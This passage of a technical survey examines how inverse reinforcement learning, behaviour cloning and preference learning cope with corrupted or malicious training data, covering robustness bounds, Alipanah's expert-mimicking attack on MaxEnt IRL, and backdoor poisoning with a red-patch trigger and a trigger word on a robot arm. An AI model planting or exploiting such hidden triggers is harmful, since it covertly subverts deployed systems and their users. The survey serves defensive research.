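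The bound scales with δ^(1/4), which is 0.32 at δ = 1% and 0.56 at δ = 10%. It also contains large constants, including a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this factor is 10,000, while the largest possible total reward is 100. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound is below that maximum only when δ is below one in 100 million. The theorem does establish that the loss goes to zero as δ does.

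It also assumes that the value of an action is linear in known features, and that training can start from states covering those the best policy would visit. Without such starting states, the guarantee weakens to d²δ^(1/7) for d features, and the settings then depend on δ. Zhang and colleagues left open where the best achievable rate lies between δ and δ^(1/4). *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) treats a milder attack, in which each observed reward is fake with a fixed probability below one half.

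The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. On six simulated robots with δ = 1%, the attacker reversed the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64, using whichever multiplier did the most damage. The unprotected algorithm failed completely, while the filtered one did as well as without an attack. On the hardest task, however, the unprotected algorithm also coped with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. The filter caught more of the malicious data as the multiplier grew, so it worked best against the most conspicuous attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get past the filter.

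### Median of means for behaviour cloning

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) worked with demonstrations instead of rewards. Their attacker can choose any share δ < 1/2 of the recorded state-action pairs and change them arbitrarily. This model of corruption also covers whole malicious trajectories if all trajectories are equally long, because an attacker who supplies a share δ of the trajectories then controls the same share of the pairs.

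Ordinary cloning picks the policy with the lowest average loss, where the loss on a pair is −log π(a | s). Liu and colleagues replace the average with a median of means. Their algorithm trains a policy π and a rival policy π′ together:

1. Split the pairs at random into batches of at most 1/(3δ) pairs, so that at least two thirds of the batches contain no bad data.
2. For each batch, compute the average loss of π minus that of π′.
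3. Find the batch with the median difference.
4. Use that batch to adjust π so that the difference falls, and π′ so that it rises.
5. Repeat with a new random split.

The guarantee concerns the total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Suppose the expert's policy is on a finite list Π of candidates. Then, with probability at least 1 − p up to a constant factor in p, the average squared distance over the states the expert visits is of order

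ln(|Π|/p)/N + τ,

where N is the number of pairs and τ is the final value of the quantity the algorithm minimises. The gap in total reward is of order 1/(1 − γ)² times the square root of this expression.

Only the first term of the error is nearly the same as for cloning on clean data, though Liu and colleagues describe the whole error that way. The second term, τ, includes a part of order δ that does not shrink with more data, plus any error the optimiser leaves because the problem is not convex. The loss in reward is therefore of order √δ. With γ = 0.99 and constants omitted, the bound on this loss is below the largest possible total reward only if δ is under 0.01%.

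A policy guarantee of this kind also does not ensure that the inferred reward is accurate. In the two-route example with δ = 10%, a batch holds at most three trips, and about 69% of batches contain only safe ones. The median batch therefore contains only safe trips, and the best-fitting policy never takes the risky route. This policy differs from the expert's by only two percentage points, but the reward inferred from it gives the risky route an infinite penalty instead of −3.89.

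Liu and colleagues took 60,000 pairs from trained agents controlling four simulated robots. They changed the actions in a random share of the pairs, either to the most extreme values allowed or to uniformly random ones. As the share of corrupted pairs rose from 0 to 20%, the reward earned by ordinary cloning fell sharply, while the robust version stayed close to the expert's level on all four robots. With 15% of pairs corrupted, increasing the data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs did not bring ordinary cloning up to the expert's level. The robust version took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as cloning on clean data.

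It also beat a method that weights each pair by its probability under the previous version of the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that this feedback loop can amplify an outlier that already has a high weight. But isolated wrong actions among good ones are fairly easy to spot, and the experiments did not include coherent malicious trajectories.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the expert's actions are noisy, the error of any offline imitation method grows exponentially with the number of steps H in the worst case. Its upper bound contains the factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+2), where η is the noise level. With η = 10% and 50 steps, this factor is about 240. If each action has a 10% chance of being noisy, only about 0.5% of 50-step trajectories are free of noise. If an attacker instead supplies 10% of the trajectories, the other 90% remain intact, which is a much better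 starting point for down-weighting.

### Trimmed likelihood for comparisons

A person can also teach a reward by looking at two trajectories and choosing the better one. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual model is

P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons is the MaxEnt model with only two trajectories to choose from. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect a dataset of such comparisons and change up to a share δ of them by flipping the labels, altering the trajectories' features, or both.

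The basic method splits the data into three parts. It uses the first to make a robust estimate of how the feature differences vary, then uses that estimate to rescale the second part and filter out extreme points. This guards against extreme features, which Huber's loss alone does not. It then fits the reward by trimmed likelihood, keeping a share 1 − δ of the comparisons and stopping when a round improves the likelihood by less than δ². Finally, it trains a policy on the third part, using the inferred reward and an existing robust algorithm.

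The loop may stop short of the best solution, but Mandal and colleagues prove that any approximate stopping point is good enough for this model, provided the comparisons vary enough in every combination of features. Under weaker assumptions, they keep a set of plausible rewards and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. The table omits all constants.

| What the comparisons must cover | Order of the loss | At δ = 1% | At δ = 10% |
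|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | δ·exp(√ln(1/δ)) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| The combinations that matter for the best policy | δ^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus a condition on the best policy's average features | √δ | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Mandal and colleagues call the first rate almost optimal because it approaches δ when δ is very small. The extra factor matters at realistic shares of corrupted data, and at 10% it makes the rate worse than √δ.

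The last two bounds also contain a factor k, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the preference probabilities p that can occur. If people prefer the safe route 98% of the time, k is at least 51. The same factor, an inverse covariance, multiplied δ in the two-route example, and it again makes near-unanimous preferences the easiest to distort. The only experiments were preliminary simulations in a large grid world.

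### An error term for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, kept every comparison but gave each one a way to be wrong. Their method, R³M, adds an error term eᵢ to the model:

P(label i) = σ(mᵢ + eᵢ),

where mᵢ, the margin, is the reward of the trajectory the person preferred minus that of the other one. R³M fits the reward and the error terms together, with a penalty of λ|eᵢ| on each comparison to keep most of the terms at zero.

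Without an error term, a comparison pulls on the reward with strength 1 − σ(mᵢ), which is close to 1 when the label contradicts the current reward. A large eᵢ accounts for the surprising label, so the reward no longer has to. At a margin of −4, an error term of 10 would reduce the pull from 0.98 to 0.002. The penalty stops the term before it gets that large. For a fixed reward, the best value is

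eᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0),

and whenever this is positive the pull is exactly λ. With λ = 0.1, it works out as follows.

| Margin | Pull without the error term | Fitted error term | Pull with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

R³M therefore caps the influence of each judgement, as Huber's loss does, but never removes it completely. An honest judgement between two equally good trajectories ends up with the same influence as a blatantly false judgement.

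The cap helps only if other comparisons make it possible to tell which labels are wrong. Suppose every comparison is between the safe route and the risky one. Ordinary fitting gives a penalty of 3.89 if 2% of the labels favour the risky route, and 2.01 if 11.8% do. R³M with λ = 0.1 gives 6.19 and 4.30. These penalties are larger, but corruption still lowers the penalty by about 1.9 with either method.

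The theorem covers a one-step problem with finite numbers of situations |S| and responses |A|. If s of the n comparisons have non-zero errors of limited size, the squared error in the reward, weighted by how often the data test each difference, is at most a constant times

s/n + |S||A|/n.

Since s/n is the share of malicious labels, δ, the error itself is of order √δ, and it approaches zero only if the number of malicious labels grows more slowly than the dataset.

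This theorem does not explain why the error terms would help, because it sets the penalty so high that they have no effect. Its penalty of 1/n on an average loss corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above, where ln(1/λ − 1) is minus infinity and every fitted error term is zero. Bukharin and colleagues therefore proved a bound for ordinary fitting, and the case for R³M rests on their experiments.

The experiments closest to a malicious attack flipped the labels of the comparisons with the largest true difference in reward. The table gives the reward the deployed policy earned as a fraction of what a policy trained on the true reward earned, averaged over ten runs.

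| Robot | Method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, but mostly by less than the variation between runs, and neither method was much use at 25%. Bukharin and colleagues also chose the settings by the true reward of the resulting policies, which nobody would know in practice.

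They also added the error term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. Another model compared the answers from each version of DPO with those from before this training. The robust version won 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. Nobody had deliberately corrupted these datasets, but R³M gave positive error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary ones.

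### Weights chosen before the label arrives

Trimming and error terms both weight comparisons using their labels, so they reduce the influence of honest but surprising labels as well as corrupted ones. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid this by setting each comparison's weight before anyone labels it.

The learner works online. In each of K episodes, it runs a policy, and a person compares the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker sees each honest label and can flip up to C of them in total. The learner aims to maximise the average reward of the worst fraction α of trajectories, not the overall average.

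Let z be the difference in feature counts between the new trajectory and the reference. The learner keeps a matrix Σ that records how much it has already learned about each combination of features, and computes

u = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) and w = min(1, χ/u).

The number u is large when the learner knows little about what is being compared, which is when a false label would do the most harm. The weight w caps the comparison's scaled influence at a chosen value χ, so C flipped labels can contribute at most χC.

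Suppose Σ starts at 1 for some feature, a full-weight comparison adds 0.25 to it, and χ = 0.2. The first comparison involving that feature has a weight of 0.2, and the weight reaches 1 after about 160 comparisons. The weighting slows down learning about anything new, whether or not an attacker is present. In return, the weights don't depend on the labels, so an attacker cannot change a comparison's weight by choosing its label, and honest labeling errors still average out.

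The regret is the total shortfall over all K episodes compared with the best policy. When the environment's dynamics are known, it is at most of order

dk√(K/α) + dkC/α,

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, with d features and k as defined above. If the attacker flips a constant share of labels, so that C = δK, the average loss per episode settles at order dkδ/α. That is linear in δ, a better rate than √δ, but with α = 0.2 the focus on bad outcomes multiplies it by five. The user has to supply an upper limit on C.

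Ni and Lai tested a small two-step problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped labels and α = 0.2. Under four kinds of attack, the weighted method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that made the same allowance for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. A third version that ignored corruption could have lower regret than either, because it explored less cautiously. However, with 80 flipped labels (1.3% of the total), its range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in all ten trials.

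### What carries over to demonstrations

A comparison consists of two trajectories and a label saying which is preferred. An attacker who can only flip labels can reverse that preference but can't change what the trajectories contain. A demonstration has no separate label, so an attacker who corrupts one chooses all the evidence in it, both states and actions. Mandal and colleagues' attacker is the closest to this because it can alter features as well as labels.

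Ni and Lai's weights lose their main advantage when applied to demonstrations. In a comparison, an uncorrupted label is random once the features are fixed, so weights based on features introduce no systematic error. In MaxEnt IRL, the feature counts are the data, and weighting by them changes their average. On clean data, halving the weight of risky trips because they are unusual would move the inferred θ from −3.89 to −4.58.

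R³M's error terms carry over to demonstrations even less well. They pick out labels to which the model assigns low probability, but when thousands of routes are possible, almost every demonstration has low probability, including the uncorrupted ones. Adding an error term to the reward of each demonstrated trajectory would give nearly all of them the same capped influence on the learned reward, and weighting demonstrations equally gives the same result as not weighting them. Outliers can be identified only by comparing demonstrations with each other or with better alternatives, as the trimming and reliability methods do.

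### The nearest results to a guarantee for IRL

No published theorem appears to bound the error of a reward learned by IRL, or of the policy deployed on it, when a share of the trajectories is malicious. The nearest results concern online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, an expert chooses from a set of options described by d features, always picking the option with the highest weighted sum of features. The weights are hidden from the learner, which recommends an option before seeing the expert's choice. The learner's regret is the total amount by which its recommendations score below the expert's choices under the expert's weights. If the environment is known, the possible trajectories from a given start form such a set of options, so demonstrations by a perfectly consistent expert fit this description.

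Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* that the regret stays below a constant times d + C, however many rounds there are. C is the total corruption, found by adding up how much worse each bad choice was than the learner's recommendation. The algorithm moves its estimate of the weights towards whatever the expert chose, without trying to identify bad choices. It takes smaller steps in directions it has already explored, and shrinks all its steps if the user expects a lot of corruption. If the user underestimates the corruption, an attacker can push the estimate so far off that the remaining steps are too small to bring it back, even if every later choice is honest.

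*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) doesn't need that limit, but it covers only certain menus, such as those where the chooser picks a fixed number of items from a list. Each choice implies that some features have higher weights than others. When these rankings contradict one another, at least one choice must have been corrupted, and the algorithm restarts. The regret bound is of order (C + 1)·d·ln d, where C now counts corrupted rounds. With 22 features, as in the Pittsburgh taxi study, each corrupted round adds on the order of 68 to the bound. An earlier paper, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), also handles an unknown amount of corruption, with a bound that grows slowly with the number of rounds.

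The setting of these results differs from IRL in two important ways. An honest expert's inconsistent choices count toward the corruption allowance, whereas MaxEnt IRL assumes some inconsistency. The online learner also keeps receiving honest choices that correct its mistakes, while a reward inferred from a fixed dataset is not corrected this way before it is used.

The idea behind Zhang and colleagues' lower bound does apply to IRL. In the two-route example, the expert and a 10% malicious share produce 11.8% risky trips. An expert who takes the risky route 13.1% of the time, mixed with 10% malicious trips that are all safe, produces the same data. The correct value of θ is −3.89 in the first case and −1.89 in the second. No method can distinguish the two cases using the routes alone, so any method's estimate must be wrong by at least 1.0 in one of them.

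Combining two existing results could give an upper bound on the error in θ. In MaxEnt IRL, the model's average feature counts enter every trajectory's gradient equally. SEVER subtracts the mean gradient, which cancels them, so its filter would depend only on the trajectories' own feature counts and could run once, before any fitting. A filter of this type estimates the average feature counts to within order √δ standard deviations, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound converts that error into an error in θ. For the two-route example at δ = 10%, the combined bound would be about 3.6, leaving out the filter's constant. That is nearly as large as the penalty, and it assumes that their bound still holds so far from the correct weights.

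## Malicious trajectories built to resemble the expert's, 2025

None of these results directly covers MaxEnt IRL, and few of the earlier experiments used data designed to mislead. The main test of MaxEnt IRL against a deliberate attack is Alipanah's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. It builds on Alipanah and Pant (2025), *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL*, a conference paper written with the thesis supervisor. The attacker tries to do as much harm as possible with trajectories that stay close to the expert's.

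### What the attacker knows, and the similarity bound

Alipanah assumes that the attacker knows how the environment works, the expert's true reward weights, and the expert's policy or demonstrations. The attacker supplies a share δ of the dataset and can't alter the IRL algorithm. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case to plan for. (The web page for the conference paper calls the attack "black-box", which doesn't fit the thesis's assumption of full knowledge.)

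The attacker's aim is for the deployed policy to earn as little true reward as possible. To avoid detection, the attacker's feature expectations μ_A must stay within a distance ρ of the expert's:

‖μ_A − μ_E‖ ≤ ρ,

where the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The features are counts of visits to each square of a grid, according to the project's code repository, CL2-UWaterloo's *Adversarial Attacks on Maximum Entropy IRL*. If the attacker spends one visit per trajectory in a dangerous square where the expert would have been at the goal, and otherwise behaves the same, the distance is √2, or about 1.4.

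The bound applies only to the average of the malicious trajectories, so a few of them can look nothing like the expert's even under a tight bound, provided the rest are close. A defender who compares only averages could miss those few, while a check on each trajectory might catch them. Mixing the malicious trajectories with the expert's also makes the change harder to see, because the average of the whole dataset moves by at most δρ. With δ = 10% and ρ = 1, no square's average count changes by more than 0.1 visits.

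### How the attacker's value mixes with the expert's

Suppose the deployed policy exactly matches the average feature counts of the mixed data, (1 − δ)μ_E + δμ_A, as the fitted MaxEnt model does. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the policy's true value mixes in the same proportions:

V = (1 − δ)V_E + δV_A = V_E − δ(V_E − V_A),

where V_E and V_A are the average true rewards of the expert's and the attacker's own behaviour. Alipanah uses this to prove that the most damaging attack within the bound is the one whose own trajectories earn the least true reward.

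The formula gives an upper bound on the damage. The gap V_E − V_A is at most ρ times the length of the true weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), so the loss is at most δρ times that length. Halving either the malicious share δ or the permitted distance ρ halves this bound.

### Where the formula may fail

The formula assumes that the deployed policy reproduces the averages in the data, but a policy that maximises the inferred reward may not. In the two-route example, suppose a risky trip scores −10 and a safe one scores 0. The expert's value is −0.2 and the attacker's is −10, so the formula gives −1.18 at δ = 10%. A planner that always picks the route with the higher inferred reward still takes the safe one and scores 0, better than the expert. At δ = 50%, 51% of the trips in the data are risky, and the risky route has the higher inferred reward. The planner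 then takes it every time and scores −10, while the formula gives −5.1.

Maximisation can therefore turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse. It also undermines the proof about the best attack. Against a planner, making trajectories worse helps an attacker only if it changes a decision, so the trajectories with the lowest true reward are not necessarily the most harmful.

Randomness in the environment can cause another mismatch, because the original MaxEnt formula may then fit a distribution over trajectories that no policy can produce. This problem is probably minor in Alipanah's thesis, because its algorithm averages over possible next states as it plans, as the causal-entropy version does.

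The true reward must also depend only on the features that the method matches. A grid with one feature per square meets this condition automatically. With a short list of features, such as the 22 in the taxi study, the deployed policy could match the expert's average on every feature and still differ from the expert in a way that affects the true reward.

### The two grid worlds

Alipanah tested the attack in two simulated grids, generating 1,000 trajectories each from an expert, a malicious policy and a random policy. The expert was imperfect but chose better actions more often than worse ones. Each training set mixed 1,000 of these trajectories. Alipanah ran MaxEnt IRL on each set and used the true reward to score the policy deployed afterward.

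In CliffWorld, the agent has ten steps to get past a cliff to a goal. The goal gives +10 points, each cliff square −10, and each step −1. In Four Rooms, the agent has 50 steps to get through narrow doorways. The goal gives +1, a single hazardous square −3, and each step −1. Alipanah averaged the results over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms. All episodes had the same length, because a learner can otherwise score well just by making episodes longer or shorter.

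The baseline was a random policy that chose actions uniformly at random, subject to the same bound ρ as the malicious policy. Comparing the two separates the effect of choosing actions to cause harm from the effect of merely differing from the expert.

In CliffWorld, 10% malicious data reduced the deployed policy's return about as much as 50% random data. The malicious trajectories made most of their mistakes near the cliff edge. Alipanah had chosen this measure of distance because it favours many small changes over a few large ones. But the most harmful change of a given size alters each square's count in proportion to that square's reward, which in CliffWorld puts nearly all of the change on the goal and the cliff.

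In Four Rooms, returns fell more gradually as δ and ρ increased. Malicious data still did more harm than random data, but by a smaller margin.

### How close to the expert is close?

The harm depended strongly on ρ. The returns in the table are approximate readings from the scales of Alipanah's plots, for policies trained on malicious data alone. The losses are calculated from the value formula for a dataset that is 10% malicious. With expert data only, returns were about 16 in CliffWorld and about 0 in Four Rooms.

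| Environment | ρ | Return with only malicious data | Calculated loss at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWorld | 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| CliffWorld | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| CliffWorld | 5 | −60 | 7.6 |
| CliffWorld | 10 | −80 | 9.6 |
| Four Rooms | 1 | −3.5 | 0.35 |
| Four Rooms | 10 | −25 | 2.5 |
| Four Rooms | 30 | −80 | 8 |

The calculations agree well with the plots for mixed data. At δ = 10%, the plotted returns fall to about 6 in CliffWorld and −8 in Four Rooms, close to the formula's values at the largest ρ. At δ = 25%, the formula gives −8 for CliffWorld, and the plotted return falls to about −10. Alipanah also describes the decline as often linear.

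This is somewhat surprising, because the thesis describes the deployed policy as maximising the inferred reward, and a strict maximiser should change abruptly. Either the deployed policies kept some randomness, or averaging over many seeds smoothed out the jumps. If the averaging smoothed them out, a single deployed policy might do much better or much worse than the average curve.

The largest values of ρ barely constrain the attacker. In CliffWorld, a return of −80 means spending about eight of the ten steps in the cliff. If an expert crosses eight squares and then spends two steps at the goal, while an attacker walks off the cliff at once and stays there, the distance between their visit counts is about 9.6. The attacker therefore satisfies the bound at ρ = 10, even though the two trajectories are easy to tell apart.

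An attacker who resembles the expert causes much less harm. At ρ = 1, the calculated loss in CliffWorld is 1.6 points, about a tenth of the expert's return. Five cliff squares and the goal each have a reward of magnitude 10, so the weight vector has a length of about 25, and no attack with ρ = 1 and δ = 10% can reduce the return by more than about 2.5 points while the formula holds. Even a small loss can matter for safety, though. Moving one visit from the goal to the cliff lowers the return by 20 points, so a loss of 1.6 could mean one extra cliff visit in every 12 or 13 trajectories.

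### Three figures for the same attack

The thesis and two related publications describe the damage differently. The thesis compares 10% malicious data with 50% random data. In the conference paper's abstract, Alipanah and Pant compare equal shares and report that altering 10% of the demonstrations did up to three times as much damage as adding 10% random trajectories. Their poster, *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), reports an absolute drop of about 10 points in CliffWorld at a 10% malicious share.

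The 10-point drop matches the calculated loss of 9.6 at ρ = 10, where the attacker has almost complete freedom. It is not the effect of an attack that is hard to distinguish from the expert. According to the poster, closely imitating the expert's features limits the damage even when the malicious share is high.

The other two figures are harder to reconcile. If losses are proportional to the share of bad data, and 10% malicious data does as much harm as 50% random data, then malicious data should be five times as harmful at equal shares. The figure of three fits only if the harm from random data grows more slowly than its share, or if the comparisons used different values of ρ. The second explanation is plausible because the ratio depends on ρ. Once the bound is loose enough to allow fully random behaviour, loosening it further makes the malicious policy more harmful but not the random one.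 The thesis doesn't give the value of ρ for its comparison with 50% random data.

### Why Four Rooms looked more robust

Alipanah attributes the milder results in Four Rooms to more squares, longer episodes and smaller penalties. The smaller penalties alone could explain most of the difference. Moving one visit from the goal to the worst square lowers the score by 20 points in CliffWorld and 4 in Four Rooms, a ratio of five. At small values of ρ, a fully malicious dataset loses about 16 points per unit of ρ in CliffWorld and about 3 in Four Rooms, nearly the same ratio.

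The same ρ is also a tighter limit when episodes are longer. A distance of 10 is as large as a full ten-step episode in CliffWorld, but only a fifth of an episode in Four Rooms. At ρ = 30, the calculated loss in Four Rooms at δ = 10% is 8 points, not far below the worst case in CliffWorld. A developer therefore can't infer from these results that a large environment is safe. They have to compare ρ with the episode length and the size of the rewards.

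### Separating the trajectories by learned embeddings

Alipanah also tried to detect the malicious trajectories without labels, using a variational autoencoder. This is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the original from them. The encoder converted a whole trajectory of states and actions into such a list, called an embedding, and the decoder predicted the actions from the embedding and the states. If expert and malicious trajectories differ in structure, their embeddings should form separate groups.

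In Four Rooms, two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed the expert trajectories in a distinct cluster, and malicious trajectories with larger ρ were further from it. In CliffWorld, the two kinds overlapped. The expert trajectories split into several small groups, and some malicious ones lay close to them.

The comparison may make Four Rooms look easier than it is. The smallest ρ in its plots was 5, whereas the CliffWorld plots went down to 0.1, so the closest imitations appeared only in CliffWorld. The Four Rooms plots also included attackers with ρ of 80, 150 and 300. Two trajectories of 50 steps can't be more than about 71 apart, so these attackers had no effective limit. The Four Rooms network also trained for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for CliffWorld.

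The plots colour each trajectory by its true source, which a defender would not know. A defender using the embeddings would have to draw a boundary without the colours and would misclassify some trajectories of both kinds. Alipanah reports no detection rates, so it is unclear how many malicious trajectories such a filter would remove or how many expert ones it would discard. The thesis concludes that detection is promising but unreliable, and that inherently robust IRL methods would be better than a separate filter.

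### Undisguised malicious trajectories in the Delft study

In *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) against malicious demonstrators that did not try to resemble the expert. AIRL works like GAIL, but its classifier is structured to yield a reward function. The malicious demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward with its sign reversed, so they collected as many penalties as possible.

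The tests used a small grid where an agent collects gold and a gem while avoiding dragons, and two versions of a spacecraft-landing game. In all three, AIRL did about as well with 10% malicious demonstrations as with none, but it failed to learn with 25% or 50%. Koev's conclusion that even a small portion of malicious demonstrations had a great impact is therefore stronger than the 10% results support.

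Each result comes from a single training run, so moderate damage would have been hard to see. In the first landing game, the run without conflicting data scored 264. A 40–60 mixture of demonstrators who approached from the left and the right scored 180, although none of them was malicious and a 50–50 mixture scored 274. Koev suggests that chance differences between runs may explain the low score. Such variation could hide a loss of the size that the value formula predicts at δ = 10%.

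The grid with gold and a gem also shows that AIRL doesn't always average its demonstrators. In one test, half of the demonstrators fetched only the gold and half only the gem. A policy that matched their averages would collect each item about half the time. Koev found that the inferred reward was positive for the gold and negative for the gem, and none of the agents trained on conflicting data collected both. If AIRL can reward one group's behavior and penalize the other's, the value formula can't predict how a malicious minority would affect it.

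*Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (Alipanah, 2025) describes a follow-up attack on the same algorithm. It reports that a reward depending only on states came closer to the true reward, but weaknesses remained when it was reused elsewhere. The project description gives no figures.

### Poisoned datasets for behaviour cloning

Attacks on behaviour cloning can be much harder to notice, because the attacker doesn't have to make the policy worse in general. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied backdoors, which are hidden associations that change a policy's behaviour only when a particular signal appears. They trained a car-racing policy on camera images, after adding a small red patch to some of the images in which the expert was accelerating and leaving every action unchanged.

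Marking 5% of those images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the trained policy accelerate 96% of the time when the patch appeared, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, it drove almost as well as the clean policy, with an average reward of 839 against 841, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem.

The damage depended on when the patch appeared. When it appeared at 100 random moments, the average reward fell from 833 to 795. When Kalra and colleagues instead chose moments at which accelerating was likely to be a serious mistake, the average reward fell to −4,732.

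These results suggest that down-weighting has limits. The expert took every action in the dataset, so methods that score a demonstration by its actions would give the altered images about as much weight as clean ones. The attack also has a different target from Alipanah's. Under the value formula, a backdoor causes almost no loss until somebody triggers it. A MaxEnt reward with a short list of chosen features has no feature for a red patch and probably couldn't learn the association, but a neural reward function that reads images might. Kalra and colleagues trained only policies, so they did not test whether a reward function would learn it.

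Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, moved this kind of attack to a real robot arm that follows written instructions. They added three poisoned recordings, each pairing a trigger word with a fixed arm position, to 320 clean ones. The robot never completed its task of placing a toy brick on a square when the instruction contained the trigger word. Its success rate on instructions without the word was about 50%, the same as after clean training.

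A single poisoned recording reduced the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. The fair baseline is 27.8%, the clean model's rate with the same unfamiliar word, rather than 50%. Unlike the altered driving images, these recordings are conspicuous because the commanded position never changes. A check on each trajectory might well find them, and Bühler and Schutera recommend research on detecting anomalous trajectories. They also note that 1% of a community robotics collection of 22,900 recordings is about 230, but they don't know whether the attack works at that scale.

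### Defences since the thesis

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the attack on MaxEnt IRL or tested a defence against it. The defences published in 2026 address related problems. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence that runs while the robot is operating. It finds suspicious objects in parts of the camera image that don't matter for the task and removes them before the image reaches the policy, but it doesn't reduce the weight of poisoned demonstrations in training.

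*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns how far to trust each person who compares trajectories. The trust value can be negative, in which case the method reverses that person's preferences and learns from them. In simulations with three reliable people and one adversary, a stabilised version found the correct solution on all 200 seeds, while the standard version did so on about 16% to 39%. An adversary who reversed only some of the preferences received a trust value near or slightly above zero.

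Reversal would not work against an attacker who has to stay within a small ρ. Most of the attacker's demonstrations would be close to the expert's behaviour, so treating them as examples of what to avoid would penalise good behaviour along with bad.

Alipanah ends with three proposals for making IRL itself robust. One is to choose a reward that performs well even under the worst plausible set of demonstrations. Another is to infer separate rewards from different subsets of the data and follow their consensus, which resembles the median of means. The third is to use robust statistics to down-weight outlier trajectories automatically. Alipanah describes this third idea in one sentence, without specifying an estimator or reporting an experiment.

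## What down-weighting achieves when the malicious share is small

Alipanah's suggestion is easy to implement because a MaxEnt fit depends only on average feature counts. Replacing the ordinary average with a robust one gives a robust version of the method. There is no published experiment, but some arithmetic gives a fair idea of what to expect.

A small group of malicious trajectories has to be conspicuous to do much harm. Let σ be the standard deviation of some feature count among honest trajectories. To move the average by 0.1σ, malicious trajectories that make up 10% of the data have to lie only 1σ from the honest average, where they blend in. At 1%, they have to lie 10σ away, and at 0.1%, they have to lie 100σ away, which is impossible for most features. Robust estimators are good at removing such distant data, but they do much worse when the attacker imitates something that experts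 do rarely.

### Replacing the average

A robust MaxEnt IRL could work like this:

1. Compute the feature counts φ(τᵢ) of every trajectory.
2. Use a robust estimator, such as the filter for excess variance, to give each trajectory a weight, and compute the weighted average.
3. Fit θ as usual, until the model's average feature counts equal the weighted average.

The method computes the weights once, before any planning, whereas trimmed likelihood has to refit the reward every time the weights change. The method needs a fixed list of features, so it doesn't apply directly to neural reward functions that learn their own.

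*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) analyses this replacement, which it calls plug-in estimation, for exponential families such as the MaxEnt trajectory model. It compares plug-in estimation with keeping the usual fitting procedure but estimating the gradient robustly at every step. In the paper's linear regression experiments, the plug-in error grew with the number of features, but the robust-gradient error did not.

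In MaxEnt IRL, choosing between the trajectories' gradients and their feature counts makes no difference, because the two differ only by a constant shared by all trajectories.

### How far a lower weight reduces the share

Suppose every honest trajectory has a weight of 1 and every malicious one has a weight of w. The malicious trajectories then make up an effective share of

δw / (1 − δ + δw).

At δ = 10%, giving malicious trajectories a weight of w = 0.5 reduces their effective share to 5.3%, and a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 1.1%. When δ is small, the effective share is close to δw. The shift in average feature counts and the loss under Alipanah's value formula fall in the same proportion as the share. In CliffWorld at ρ = 10, a weight of 0.1 would cut the calculated loss from 9.6 points to about 1.1.

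The formula assumes that the method does not down-weight honest trajectories. This is impossible in the two-route example, because the expert's own risky trips look the same as the attacker's and get the same weight. Giving every risky trip a weight of w changes θ by ln w. At δ = 10%, a weight of 0.153 moves the contaminated estimate from −2.01 to the correct −3.89. On clean data, the same weight would move a correct estimate of −3.89 to −5.77.

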